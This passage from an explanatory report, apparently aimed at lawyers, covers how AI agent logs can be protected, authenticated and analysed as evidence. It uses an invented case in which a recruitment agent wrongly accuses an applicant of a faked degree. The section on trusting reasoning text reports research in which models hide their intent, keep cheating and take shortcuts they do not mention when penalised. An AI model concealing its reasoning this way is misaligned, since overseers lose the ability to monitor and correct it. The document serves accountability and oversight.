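The methods for checking logs are decades old, and several research groups have adapted them to agents. Of these groups, Bindschaedler and colleagues tested their design against tampering most directly. Their prototype links entries in a hash chain, builds a Merkle tree for every 100 entries and posts a hash for each batch to a public blockchain, where the log's holder can't replace it.

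The researchers tested edits, deletions and reorderings at ten positions in an artificial log of 10,000 entries. The chain alone caught every reordering but only nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions. It missed changes to the final entry because, in this design, each entry stores the hash of the one before it, so no hash in the chain covers the last entry. Adding the Merkle trees caught those changes too. Neither method caught forks, which are second versions of the log that split off from the original. The researchers detected all ten forks by comparing them with hashes already stored externally.

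Recording a protected entry took a median of 47.6 microseconds, compared with 20.3 for plain logging, and used 512 bytes instead of 272. Projecting from 100 transactions on a test network, posting the hashes for 100,000 entries would cost about $2.30 on a low-cost blockchain, or $6,885 on Ethereum's main network. At one entry per second, a holder would have up to 100 seconds to alter the log before the next hash went out. Posting a hash every ten entries instead of every 100 would cut this to ten seconds and raise the cost on the low-cost blockchain to about $23. The holder can also delay posting, so somebody has to watch for late hashes.

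The prototype encrypts each entry with its own key, which would suit a case like the applicant's because the employer could release the keys for three entries out of a thousand and keep the rest unreadable. But if a court ordered the employer to hand over the key for a whole batch, the recipient could read every entry in that batch.

Nian and colleagues take their figures from Aegis, a system that checks each tool call before it runs and then signs and chains the record. Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call over 1,000 calls, which is negligible when a model takes one to 30 seconds to respond. That time includes checking whether to allow the call, so it overstates how much time the logging adds. They report results on speed and on blocking attacks, but none on attempts to alter the records. They also describe a method for identifying which agent wrote a text when logs are missing,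 using statistical patterns hidden in the text. After the researchers removed all the agents' names, the method attributed about 21–24% of the text correctly, compared with at most about 4% for other methods. That is impressive as research but too inaccurate to rely on in court, and the method works only if the operator installed it beforehand.

In Audita, a logging system for groups of agents and robots, each message carries its author's signature and cites the earlier messages that led to it. Du and Chen ran 450 forgery tests, and none of the forged messages passed verification. When they removed the signatures and seals, the same forgeries caused their analysis to assign blame to an innocent party every time. In 450 deletion tests, the system flagged each missing message and identified its author, but it couldn't restore the content. Each signed message took 393 bytes, and the record of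 a complete incident took 118 kilobytes. In another test, the researchers moved 31% of the agents' coordination to a channel outside the log, and the system could no longer trace part of the responsibility for the harm.

| Design | Tested | Not tested, or assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Nian and colleagues, using Aegis | Speed and blocking of attacks | Resistance of the records to tampering |
| Bindschaedler and colleagues | Edits, deletions, reordering and forks in artificial logs; speed on five real coding sessions | Real incidents; protection against unrecorded events |
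| Du and Chen | Forgery and deletion in simulated incidents | Physical robots and commercial systems; they assume nobody steals a signing key |
| Sharif | The author's own speed estimates, about 2 milliseconds per signed entry | Tampering |

This evidence doesn't show how well the designs would withstand a company with money at stake and months to prepare, but it does make cost a poor excuse for leaving a log unprotected. The more likely reason is that nobody requires the protection. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that Article 12 of the AI Act doesn't prescribe cryptographic protection against tampering.

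### The state of the IETF drafts

The IETF has no agreed standard for agent records. Anyone can submit a draft, and Sharif's was an individual submission that no working group had adopted when it first appeared in March 2026. The current version is dated 19 August 2026 and expires on 19 February 2027 unless he replaces it. It says the AI Act's logging duties took effect in August 2026, but the EU had already postponed them. A vendor that advertises compliance with an "IETF standard" for agent logs is probably referring to a draft like this one.

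Kühlewind (2026), in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, asked the IETF for a session to form a working group that would define a common format for audit records and a way to follow a request from the user's original instruction through several companies' systems. This would have helped an injured person whose evidence is spread among an employer, a vendor and a model company. Kühlewind is at Ericsson, and one of the other two proposers was at Microsoft. The IETF declined the request on 6 July.

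Separate drafts address similar problems. One at the IETF proposes an architecture for linking an agent's action to the user intent, task delegation and authorisation that preceded it. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposes a format for recording an agent's messages in a way that others can verify. Until one of these has wide support, an expert will have to learn each vendor's format before checking its logs.

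### A checklist for a disclosed log

Several of these checks come from Sharif's draft, but most also work on an ordinary log with no hashes.

1. Save the file exactly as it arrived, calculate its SHA-256 hash and work only on a copy. Opening and re-saving a log in a spreadsheet can change it.
2. Compare that hash with any the holder gave earlier, such as in reply to the preservation letter.
3. Ask who or what wrote the entries, who could edit or delete them, and who holds any signing keys.
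4. Check that the session has a beginning and an end, that the numbers run without gaps, and that the total matches any closing count.
5. If there is a hash chain, recalculate it from the first entry and note where it first fails.
6. Compare the latest hash or root with a copy held by someone else, and find out when that person received it.
7. Match every tool call to a result and every approval to an action. Look for approvals recorded after the action they were supposed to authorise.
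8. Check that times never run backwards, then compare them with the times in outside logs.
9. List every deletion marker, every summary that replaced older messages and every helper agent whose own log is missing. Ask the holder to explain each one.
10. Compare the most important entries with outside copies. For the applicant, these are the warning and the register's answer.

A failed check justifies further questions but does not prove fraud. Crashes, damaged storage and export errors can also break a chain. The holder should be able to produce an error report or a backup that supports an innocent explanation. If it cannot, the applicant can ask the court to give the log less weight or to impose the penalties that apply when a party destroys evidence.

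### Authenticating the log in court

In a US federal court, the person who offers a log as evidence must first show that it is what they claim it is. Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence sets a low standard for this, requiring only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to reach that conclusion. An applicant who offers the employer's own log as evidence against the employer should rarely have trouble meeting it. A dispute is more likely when the employer offers the log, for instance to prove that the recruiter approved the warning.

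Since 2017, a written certificate from a qualified person has been able to take the place of a witness. The committee that drafted the change explained in its note to the *Federal Rules of Evidence* that calling a witness just to authenticate such records caused needless expense. Two rules apply:

- Rule 902(13) covers records generated by an electronic system. *How Two New Rules for Self-Authentication Will Save You Time and Money*, an article in the journal *Judicature*, explains that it builds on an older rule about showing that a process or system produces an accurate result.
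- Rule 902(14) covers copies of electronic data. An article on the legal news site JD Supra explains that the copy qualifies if its hash is identical to the original's.

Neither certificate proves that the applicant faked a degree. Under Rule 902(14), the employer can show that the copy in court matches the file on its server, even if someone altered that file before it was copied. Under Rule 902(13), the employer can show that its software accurately records what the agent writes, but the agent may have written something false.

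Joseph's *Self Authentication of Electronic Evidence* explains that the certificate must give reasons rather than a bare conclusion, and that the party using it must give written notice and provide both the record and the certificate in advance. This gives the other side a fair chance to challenge them. The applicant should use that time to ask the person who signed the certificate the questions in the third and sixth items of the checklist.

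Even if a log is authenticated, the court must decide whether it may rely on the contents. Courts generally don't treat text that software generates by itself as hearsay, because no person made the statement. A recruiter's typed comment can be hearsay, though the applicant can usually use an employee's work-related comment against the employer. A proposed Rule 707, published for comment in 2025 and not yet in force, would require some machine-generated conclusions to meet the reliability test for expert evidence. The rule could matter if an employer offered the agent's finding of fraud as proof that the fraud happened.

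Judges in most EU countries weigh electronic evidence freely, without a separate authentication stage. Under the EU's regulation on electronic identification and trust services (eIDAS), courts presume that a "qualified" time stamp from an approved provider shows the correct date and that the stamped data have not changed since. The presumption covers only the period after the stamp, so if an employer stamps its log in June, courts don't presume that the log was unaltered in the months before.

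In England, a party who receives a document through disclosure is treated as accepting that it is authentic unless they give notice in time that they want it proved at trial. An applicant who doubts the log must therefore say so early. The Post Office scandal is a good reason to do so. The Post Office used records from its Horizon accounting system to prosecute hundreds of people who ran its branches. In 2019 the High Court found that software errors could cause false shortfalls in branch accounts, and that staff at Fujitsu, the supplier, could change branch records remotely without the branch knowing.

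## Working out from the log what the agent did and why

A log that passes these checks still only lists events, and the applicant has to show how one led to the next. A careful reader can usually establish what the agent did, in what order and with what information. It is harder to establish why the model acted as it did, and the model's own written reasoning doesn't settle this.

### Rebuilding the events of 10 January

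Suppose the degree register holds records of two people called Kim Berg. One is the applicant, born in 1996, who graduated in 2019. The other was born in 1988 and left in 2009 without a degree. This invented extract combines the employer's agent log with the records of the vendor's approval service, in order of the times they show:

| Time shown | Recorded by | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 14:02:50 | Agent software | Vendor's rule: report suspected fraud to partner agencies. Employer's rules: check degrees with the register; ask a recruiter before sending any email |
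| 14:02:58 | Agent software | Reads application 2231: Kim Berg, born 1996, degree awarded 2019 |
| 14:03:10 | Agent software | Searches the register for "Kim Berg" |
| 14:03:12 | Agent software | Register's answer: Kim Berg, born 1988, left 2009, no degree; showing 1 of 2 matches |
| 14:03:20 | Agent software | Reasoning text: "No degree on the register, so the certificate is fake." |
| 14:03:25 | Agent software | Asks for approval: "Register shows no degree for Kim Berg. Reject and warn agency?" |
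| 14:03:26 | Agent software | Approval service acknowledges the request |
| 14:03:33 | Agent software | Records "faked degree" and sends the rejection |
| 14:03:34 | Agent software | Sends the warning to the staffing agency |
| 14:03:46 | Approval service | Receives the request |
| 14:03:52 | Approval service | Recruiter M. Lind clicks "approve" |

Lind approved the warning before it went out, although this order puts the approval 18 seconds after it. The order is wrong because the two clocks disagree, and an exchange that appears in both records shows by how much. The agent software sent its request at 14:03:25 and got the acknowledgement at 14:03:26, so the request must have arrived between those times. The approval service recorded its arrival at 14:03:46, so that clock was 20 to 21 seconds ahead. Lind therefore clicked at about 14:03:31 or 14:03:32, which is before the warning even allowing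 for the rounding of times to whole seconds.

The next task is to match each tool call to its effect outside the agent's system. The staffing agency has the warning, and the register's log should show one search for "Kim Berg" with two matches. Outside records can also show what did not happen. If the employer's file system logs each time someone opens an application and has no entry for Lind, Lind approved the rejection without looking at the certificate. The six seconds between the request and the click also suggest this.

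The applicant should then list the information the model had before each action. When it wrote that the certificate was fake, it had the applicant's year of birth and an answer about someone born eight years earlier. It also had a notice of a second record, but it never opened that record. The list should be based on the text the software sent to the model rather than the files opened during the session. In a longer session, the software might have replaced the application with a summary that left out the year of birth. The fault would then lie partly in the vendor's handling of old messages.

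Finding the first step that led to the harm means working backwards. Shah (2026) notes in *Causal Agent Replay* that the step that carries out a harmful action is usually not the one that decided on it. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) adds that the effects of an early bad decision may become visible only many steps later. Here, the warning followed from the finding of fraud, which rested on an answer about somebody else. That answer came from a search by name alone. Everything before the search was correct, so the search was the first step to go wrong. The search tool's description would show whether the agent could have added a date of birth, and if it couldn't, the problem lies in the tool's design.

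### How far to trust the reasoning text

The reasoning text in the extract supports this account. The model wrote it before anyone complained, and it fits the register's answer. But the reasoning may not have produced the decision. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes two possible routes from input to answer. The input can shape the written reasoning, which then shapes the answer, or it can shape the answer directly while the written reasoning only sounds plausible. The log could look the same either way. For example, the vendor's rule about fraud might have made the model suspicious without appearing in its reasoning.

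Early experiments showed that a model's explanation can leave out something that changed its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes one in which changing the order of multiple-choice options cut models' accuracy by up to 36%, yet their explanations never mentioned the order. In a 2025 study, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Anthropic's researchers put hints about the answer into questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the model's reasoning mentioned it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports that reasoning models mentioned the hint less than 20% of the time. The models in the 2025 study are now old, but newer ones have a similar problem.

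Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) report the most relevant recent test for agents in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*. They gave 15 open-weight models clues to a user's preferences, such as emails that revealed the user's politics, and then asked for advice on a related subject. They supplied the same clue either in the user's message or as the result of a tool call. When an answer followed the user's preference, they checked whether the reasoning text recorded a decision to tailor the answer.

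Every model recorded that decision less often when the clue came from a tool, by 8 to 77 percentage points. Telling the models to say how each source had shaped the answer narrowed the gap in unrecorded tailoring for seven models but widened it for four. The study concerned preferences, not facts such as a degree, and language models did the scoring. Still, the register's answer also reached the recruitment agent through a tool, so the applicant has reason to be cautious about what the reasoning leaves out.

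Training can make the omissions worse. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025) that models penalised for writing about cheating could learn to hide their intent and keep cheating. In October 2026, Google described a similar effect in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. During one training run, Google had accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to the model's written reasoning. The model then openly discussed 61% fewer shortcuts, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. An injured person can't tell from a log whether a model's training included an error like this, so a lawyer might reasonably ask the model company.

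However, *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research that found written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. An agent probably needs to write out its reasoning to reconcile fifty invoices. Jumping from a missing degree to an accusation of fraud takes almost no reasoning, so the reasoning logged in the recruitment example is probably relatively unreliable.

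A statement in the text is therefore better evidence than an omission. If the text read "there is a second Kim Berg, but I will not check", the applicant would have good evidence that the model had registered the notice. The text does not mention the second record, but this does not prove that the model missed it. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found cases in which the reasoning contained no false explanation but left out important parts of the decision.

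### What to infer when the reasoning is withheld

The applicant may get only a summary of the reasoning, or an encrypted copy, as with Anthropic's recent models. In *Massive Regression*, an undated discussion on Google's developer forum, someone who appears to work for Google says the company removed raw reasoning from its developer service and offers summaries and encrypted "thought signatures" instead. The same person could imagine raw reasoning becoming "a critical requirement" as models do more of their work in the reasoning steps.

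The model that writes the summary can add its own errors. If it writes that the agent "verified the applicant's education", the applicant should compare that claim with the tool calls, which are better evidence of what the agent checked. They show that the agent searched once, by name only, and never opened the second record. Usage records may also help. Model companies charge by the token, so the bill may show whether the model wrote two thousand tokens of hidden reasoning or only twenty before accusing the applicant.

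Losing the reasoning text may matter less than it seems. Gema and colleagues used another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, to detect tailored answers with and without the reasoning text. With the reasoning text, the model scored between 0.71 and 0.73, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When the clue had come from a tool, including the reasoning text made no detectable difference.

Missing inputs are a bigger loss than missing reasoning. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a language model could find the decisive step in each of 220 failed agent runs. The model was right about 30% of the time with the complete record, and about 17% of the time without the agents' inputs and the description of the system. If the employer offers a choice between the reasoning summary and the complete prompts and tool results, the applicant should take the prompts and results.

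### What it takes to rerun an agent

The best way to test a suspected cause is to run the agent again with only that one thing changed. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that anyone who blames a failure on something in an agent's history should have this evidence. Someone who only reads a finished log can't tell a cause from something that happened alongside it.

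To rerun the recruitment agent from the register's answer onwards, an expert would need:

- the exact version of the model and the settings for each call;
- every message the model had received, including the standing instructions and descriptions of its tools;
- the recorded answers from outside systems, because the register may have changed since January;
- the agent software, and the files and databases as they stood at the time;
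- the date the agent saw, and the state of any random-number generator the software used.

The expert should also replace the email tool with a dummy, or the rerun could send the agency another warning.

Even with all this, a rerun may produce a different result. A language model normally chooses each token at random from weighted options. An operator can set it to always choose the most likely token, but a busy server processes many requests together, which changes how it rounds numbers, and a tiny difference can change which token it chooses. Du and Chen found that an exact rerun requires the same model weights and random seeds, with requests run one at a time on an otherwise idle server. Customers of a cloud service rarely have those conditions, so they can only repeat the run many times and report how often each result occurs.

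Pakhomov and Nijkamp's own experiment shows that reruns can match one another and still differ from the original run. They saved 24 snapshots of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, and used a fixed script in place of a model. Copies restored from the same snapshot behaved identically, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. This happened because the snapshots left out the program's position in its sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers saved that too, all 24 matched the original.

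If the employer's expert reports that ten reruns matched each other, the applicant should ask whether they also match the January log at every step. In the experiment, the final result was the same in every case, so checking only outcomes would have missed the problem.

A rerun becomes much harder once the developer withdraws the model. Anyone who kept a copy of an open-weight model can still run it, but only the developer can run a closed one. The investigators of the Hugging Face intrusion ran into this problem within weeks. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. A court might therefore be able to order a rerun on a retired Claude model, though someone would have to pay for it.

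Testing a newer model is a poor substitute, because even if it handles the two Kim Bergs correctly, that doesn't show that the original model did. The applicant should ask early for the exact model version and its withdrawal date, and propose that both sides' experts run the tests before that date.

### Testing a suspected cause by changing one fact

Suppose the experts can still use the January model. They restart the agent at the register's answer, approve every request automatically and count how often it records "faked degree". They run three versions 100 times each, with these invented results:

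| Version | "Faked degree" in 100 runs | Difference from the original | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything as recorded | 62 | | |
| Applicant's own record in place of the other Kim Berg's | 4 | 58 fewer | 48 to 68 fewer |
| As recorded, but without the vendor's fraud rule | 57 | 5 fewer | 19 fewer to 9 more |

For two versions with n runs each, in which shares p₁ and p₂ produce the accusation, the approximate 95% margin of error is

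1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n).

For the first comparison, this gives 1.96 × √(0.62 × 0.38/100 + 0.04 × 0.96/100), or about 10 percentage points. With ten runs of each version, it would be about 32 points.

The result is strong evidence that the wrong record caused the accusation. At least 58 of the 62 accusations, or about 94%, depended on it. Civil courts in England and the United States normally require a claim to be more likely true than not, and 94% is well above that threshold. The estimate assumes that the rerun behaves as the system did in January.

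The test of the vendor's rule is inconclusive. The rule may have had no effect, or it may have caused up to about a fifth of runs to end in an accusation. To narrow the margin of error to 5 percentage points, the experts would need about 740 runs of each version. An employer that ran the test 100 times would overstate its result if it announced that the rule "made no difference".

The unchanged version accused the applicant in 62 of 100 runs, often enough that the employer could hardly call January's accusation a freak event. If it had done so in only one run, the experts would first have needed to check whether they had rebuilt the system properly.

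Several research groups use the same basic method. *ReplayRCA* (2026) scores a proposed diagnosis by how much the suggested correction raises the agent's success rate. Shah's method gives a confidence interval for every effect, though he validated it only on artificial models with known causes. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) replaces one step and reruns the later ones. If no program can carry out those later steps, *CausalFlow* predicts them instead, and a prediction would be much easier to challenge in court.

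An expert must also check what else the mistake changed. Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that a mistake can alter the world as well as the agent's history. If the false entry had gone into a database that the agent consulted again before sending the warning, correcting only the agent's messages would leave the entry in the database, and the test would understate the effect of the original mistake.

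### Research on locating the agent and step at fault

Reruns are expensive, so researchers have also tried giving the log to a language model to find the cause. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) began this work with Who&When, a collection of failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems in which people had marked the responsible agent and the decisive step. The best methods identified the agent 53.5% of the time but the exact step only 14.2%.

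The scores have improved since, but they depend heavily on the kind of failure:

| Failures tested | Best exact-step result | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, 2025 | 14.2% | Language model reading the log |
| Who&When, October 2026 | 45.4% and 33.3% on its two parts | ReCast |
| Who&When Pro, October 2026 | 91.4% | ReCast |
| LongRCA Bench, August 2026 | 24.1% | RCTA |

*ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the log to an open-weight model and uses that model's internal activity to rank the steps. It scored 91.4% on short runs into which researchers had inserted a known error. Those runs came from *Who&When Pro* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 12,326 runs, each made by exactly replaying the start of a successful run and then adding one mistake. ReCast had also trained on other runs from this collection. An injured person's log will contain errors that nobody planted,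 perhaps several.

*LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) offers a more realistic test, with 1,140 failed runs averaging 156 steps. Its method, RCTA, gathers suspicious steps and then checks whether each error was already present in earlier instructions. RCTA identified the responsible role 51.1% of the time, compared with 40.3% for always naming the most common role in each set of tasks. On a smaller sample, it found the exact step in 30% of runs with GPT-5.6 Sol and 31.5% with Kimi K3. These tools are useful for deciding where to start reading a log, but none is close to reliable enough to decide who should pay for the harm.

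People find the task hard too. When two of the study's annotators, all computer science students, marked the same run, they chose the same step only 40.3% of the time, and their choices were more than 20 steps apart in 38.1% of comparisons. Experts on opposite sides of a lawsuit may disagree as widely, even if both are honest.

Part of the disagreement comes from differing definitions of fault. LongRCA Bench defines it as the earliest decisive error that nobody repaired, which in the recruitment example is the search by name alone. Chen and colleagues look for the point at which failure became inevitable, so if a later participant had the job of catching the mistake, they blame the missed check. Applied to people as well as agents, their definition would put the fault at Lind's approval. The vendor could cite Chen and colleagues to blame the employer's recruiter, and the employer could cite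 LongRCA Bench to blame the vendor's software. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes a benchmark that accepts more than one expert's view of the same failure, which seems sensible.

### Audita's approach to shared responsibility

Du and Chen avoid choosing a single culprit. Audita, their system for keeping a tamper-evident record, also grades each participant's part in the harm. It first discards any command whose effect never reached the outcome. It then looks for the smallest set of actions whose removal would have prevented the harm. The grade is

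1 ÷ (number of actions in the set + number of other facts held fixed for the test).

The name-only search and Lind's approval each get a grade of 1, because either a proper search or a refusal by Lind would have prevented the warning on its own. If the employer's instructions had repeated the vendor's rule about reporting fraud to agencies, removing one copy would have changed nothing, but removing both would have prevented the warning, so each copy would get ½. The grades are not shares of the blame and need not add up to 1.

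A participant can cause harm without being at fault, so Audita reports separately what duty each participant had, whether they breached it, whether the breach caused the harm, and how serious the harm was. If Lind had opened the wrong file but refused the request, the report could show a breach that caused no harm, which a tool that has to name one culprit can't show.

Du and Chen tested Audita on groups of language models solving maths problems. Its average error in assigning responsibility was 0.159, compared with 0.589 for a language model reading the log. They also simulated 300 accidents in which nobody was at fault. Audita assigned no blame in any of them, while the language models named a culprit every time, even though "none" was an allowed answer. An injured person therefore has reason to be wary of an AI tool that confidently names a culprit.

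Audita's advantage depends on being able to rerun the events. On the Who&When logs, which nobody can rerun, a reduced version of Audita did no better overall than ordinary methods. The verdict also depends on the duties someone registered in advance. When Du and Chen changed only those duties and kept the causes the same, the finding of fault flipped in 69.8% of cases. If the employer wrote the list and left out any duty to compare dates of birth, Audita might find no one at fault. A court would have to decide what the duties should have been.

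### Instructions, permissions, warnings and approvals

Liability often depends less on the model's inner reasons than on what the businesses told the agent to do, what they allowed it to do, what warnings they had and who approved the action. The log shows these facts much better than it shows the model's reasons.

| Matter | What the extract shows | How good the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The vendor told the agent to report suspected fraud; the employer told it to check degrees | Strong, if the prompts are complete |
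| Permissions | The agent could email an outside agency about an applicant | Strong, because it did so; the settings show who allowed it |
| Warnings | The register's answer gave a different birth year and mentioned a second match | Strong on what the agent received; silent on whether the businesses knew of earlier mistakes |
| Approval | Lind approved within seconds, from a one-line summary | Strong, if the record includes what Lind saw |
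| The model's reasons | "No degree on the register, so the certificate is fake" | Weak alone; stronger with reruns |

One missing detail can make this evidence inconclusive. Nian and colleagues explain that checking a rule against a log can show that the agent complied, show that it broke the rule, or leave the question open. The employer's rule was to ask a recruiter before sending any email. If the log did not record which action Lind had approved, the click might have covered the rejection but not the warning, and no number of other entries would settle the point.

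The applicant may not need the model's reasons for a negligence claim. The claim could be that a careful employer would not let software accuse people of fraud after a search by name, or let a recruiter approve the accusation from one line of text. The extract supports both points, and would do so even if the reasoning text were missing or false. An expert might still need to describe ordinary practice, and the applicant would need to ask for records of earlier mix-ups to show that the employer or vendor knew of the risk.

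The agent's reasons matter more in a claim of direct discrimination, which depends on whether the employer treated someone worse because of a protected characteristic such as ethnic origin. If a foreign name counted against the applicant, the model's logged reasoning is unlikely to show it. The applicant's expert could run the same application repeatedly, changing only the name and keeping the register's results equally ambiguous, and compare how often the agent alleges fraud. The records of other applicants whose names produced several matches would show whether the same difference appeared in real decisions.
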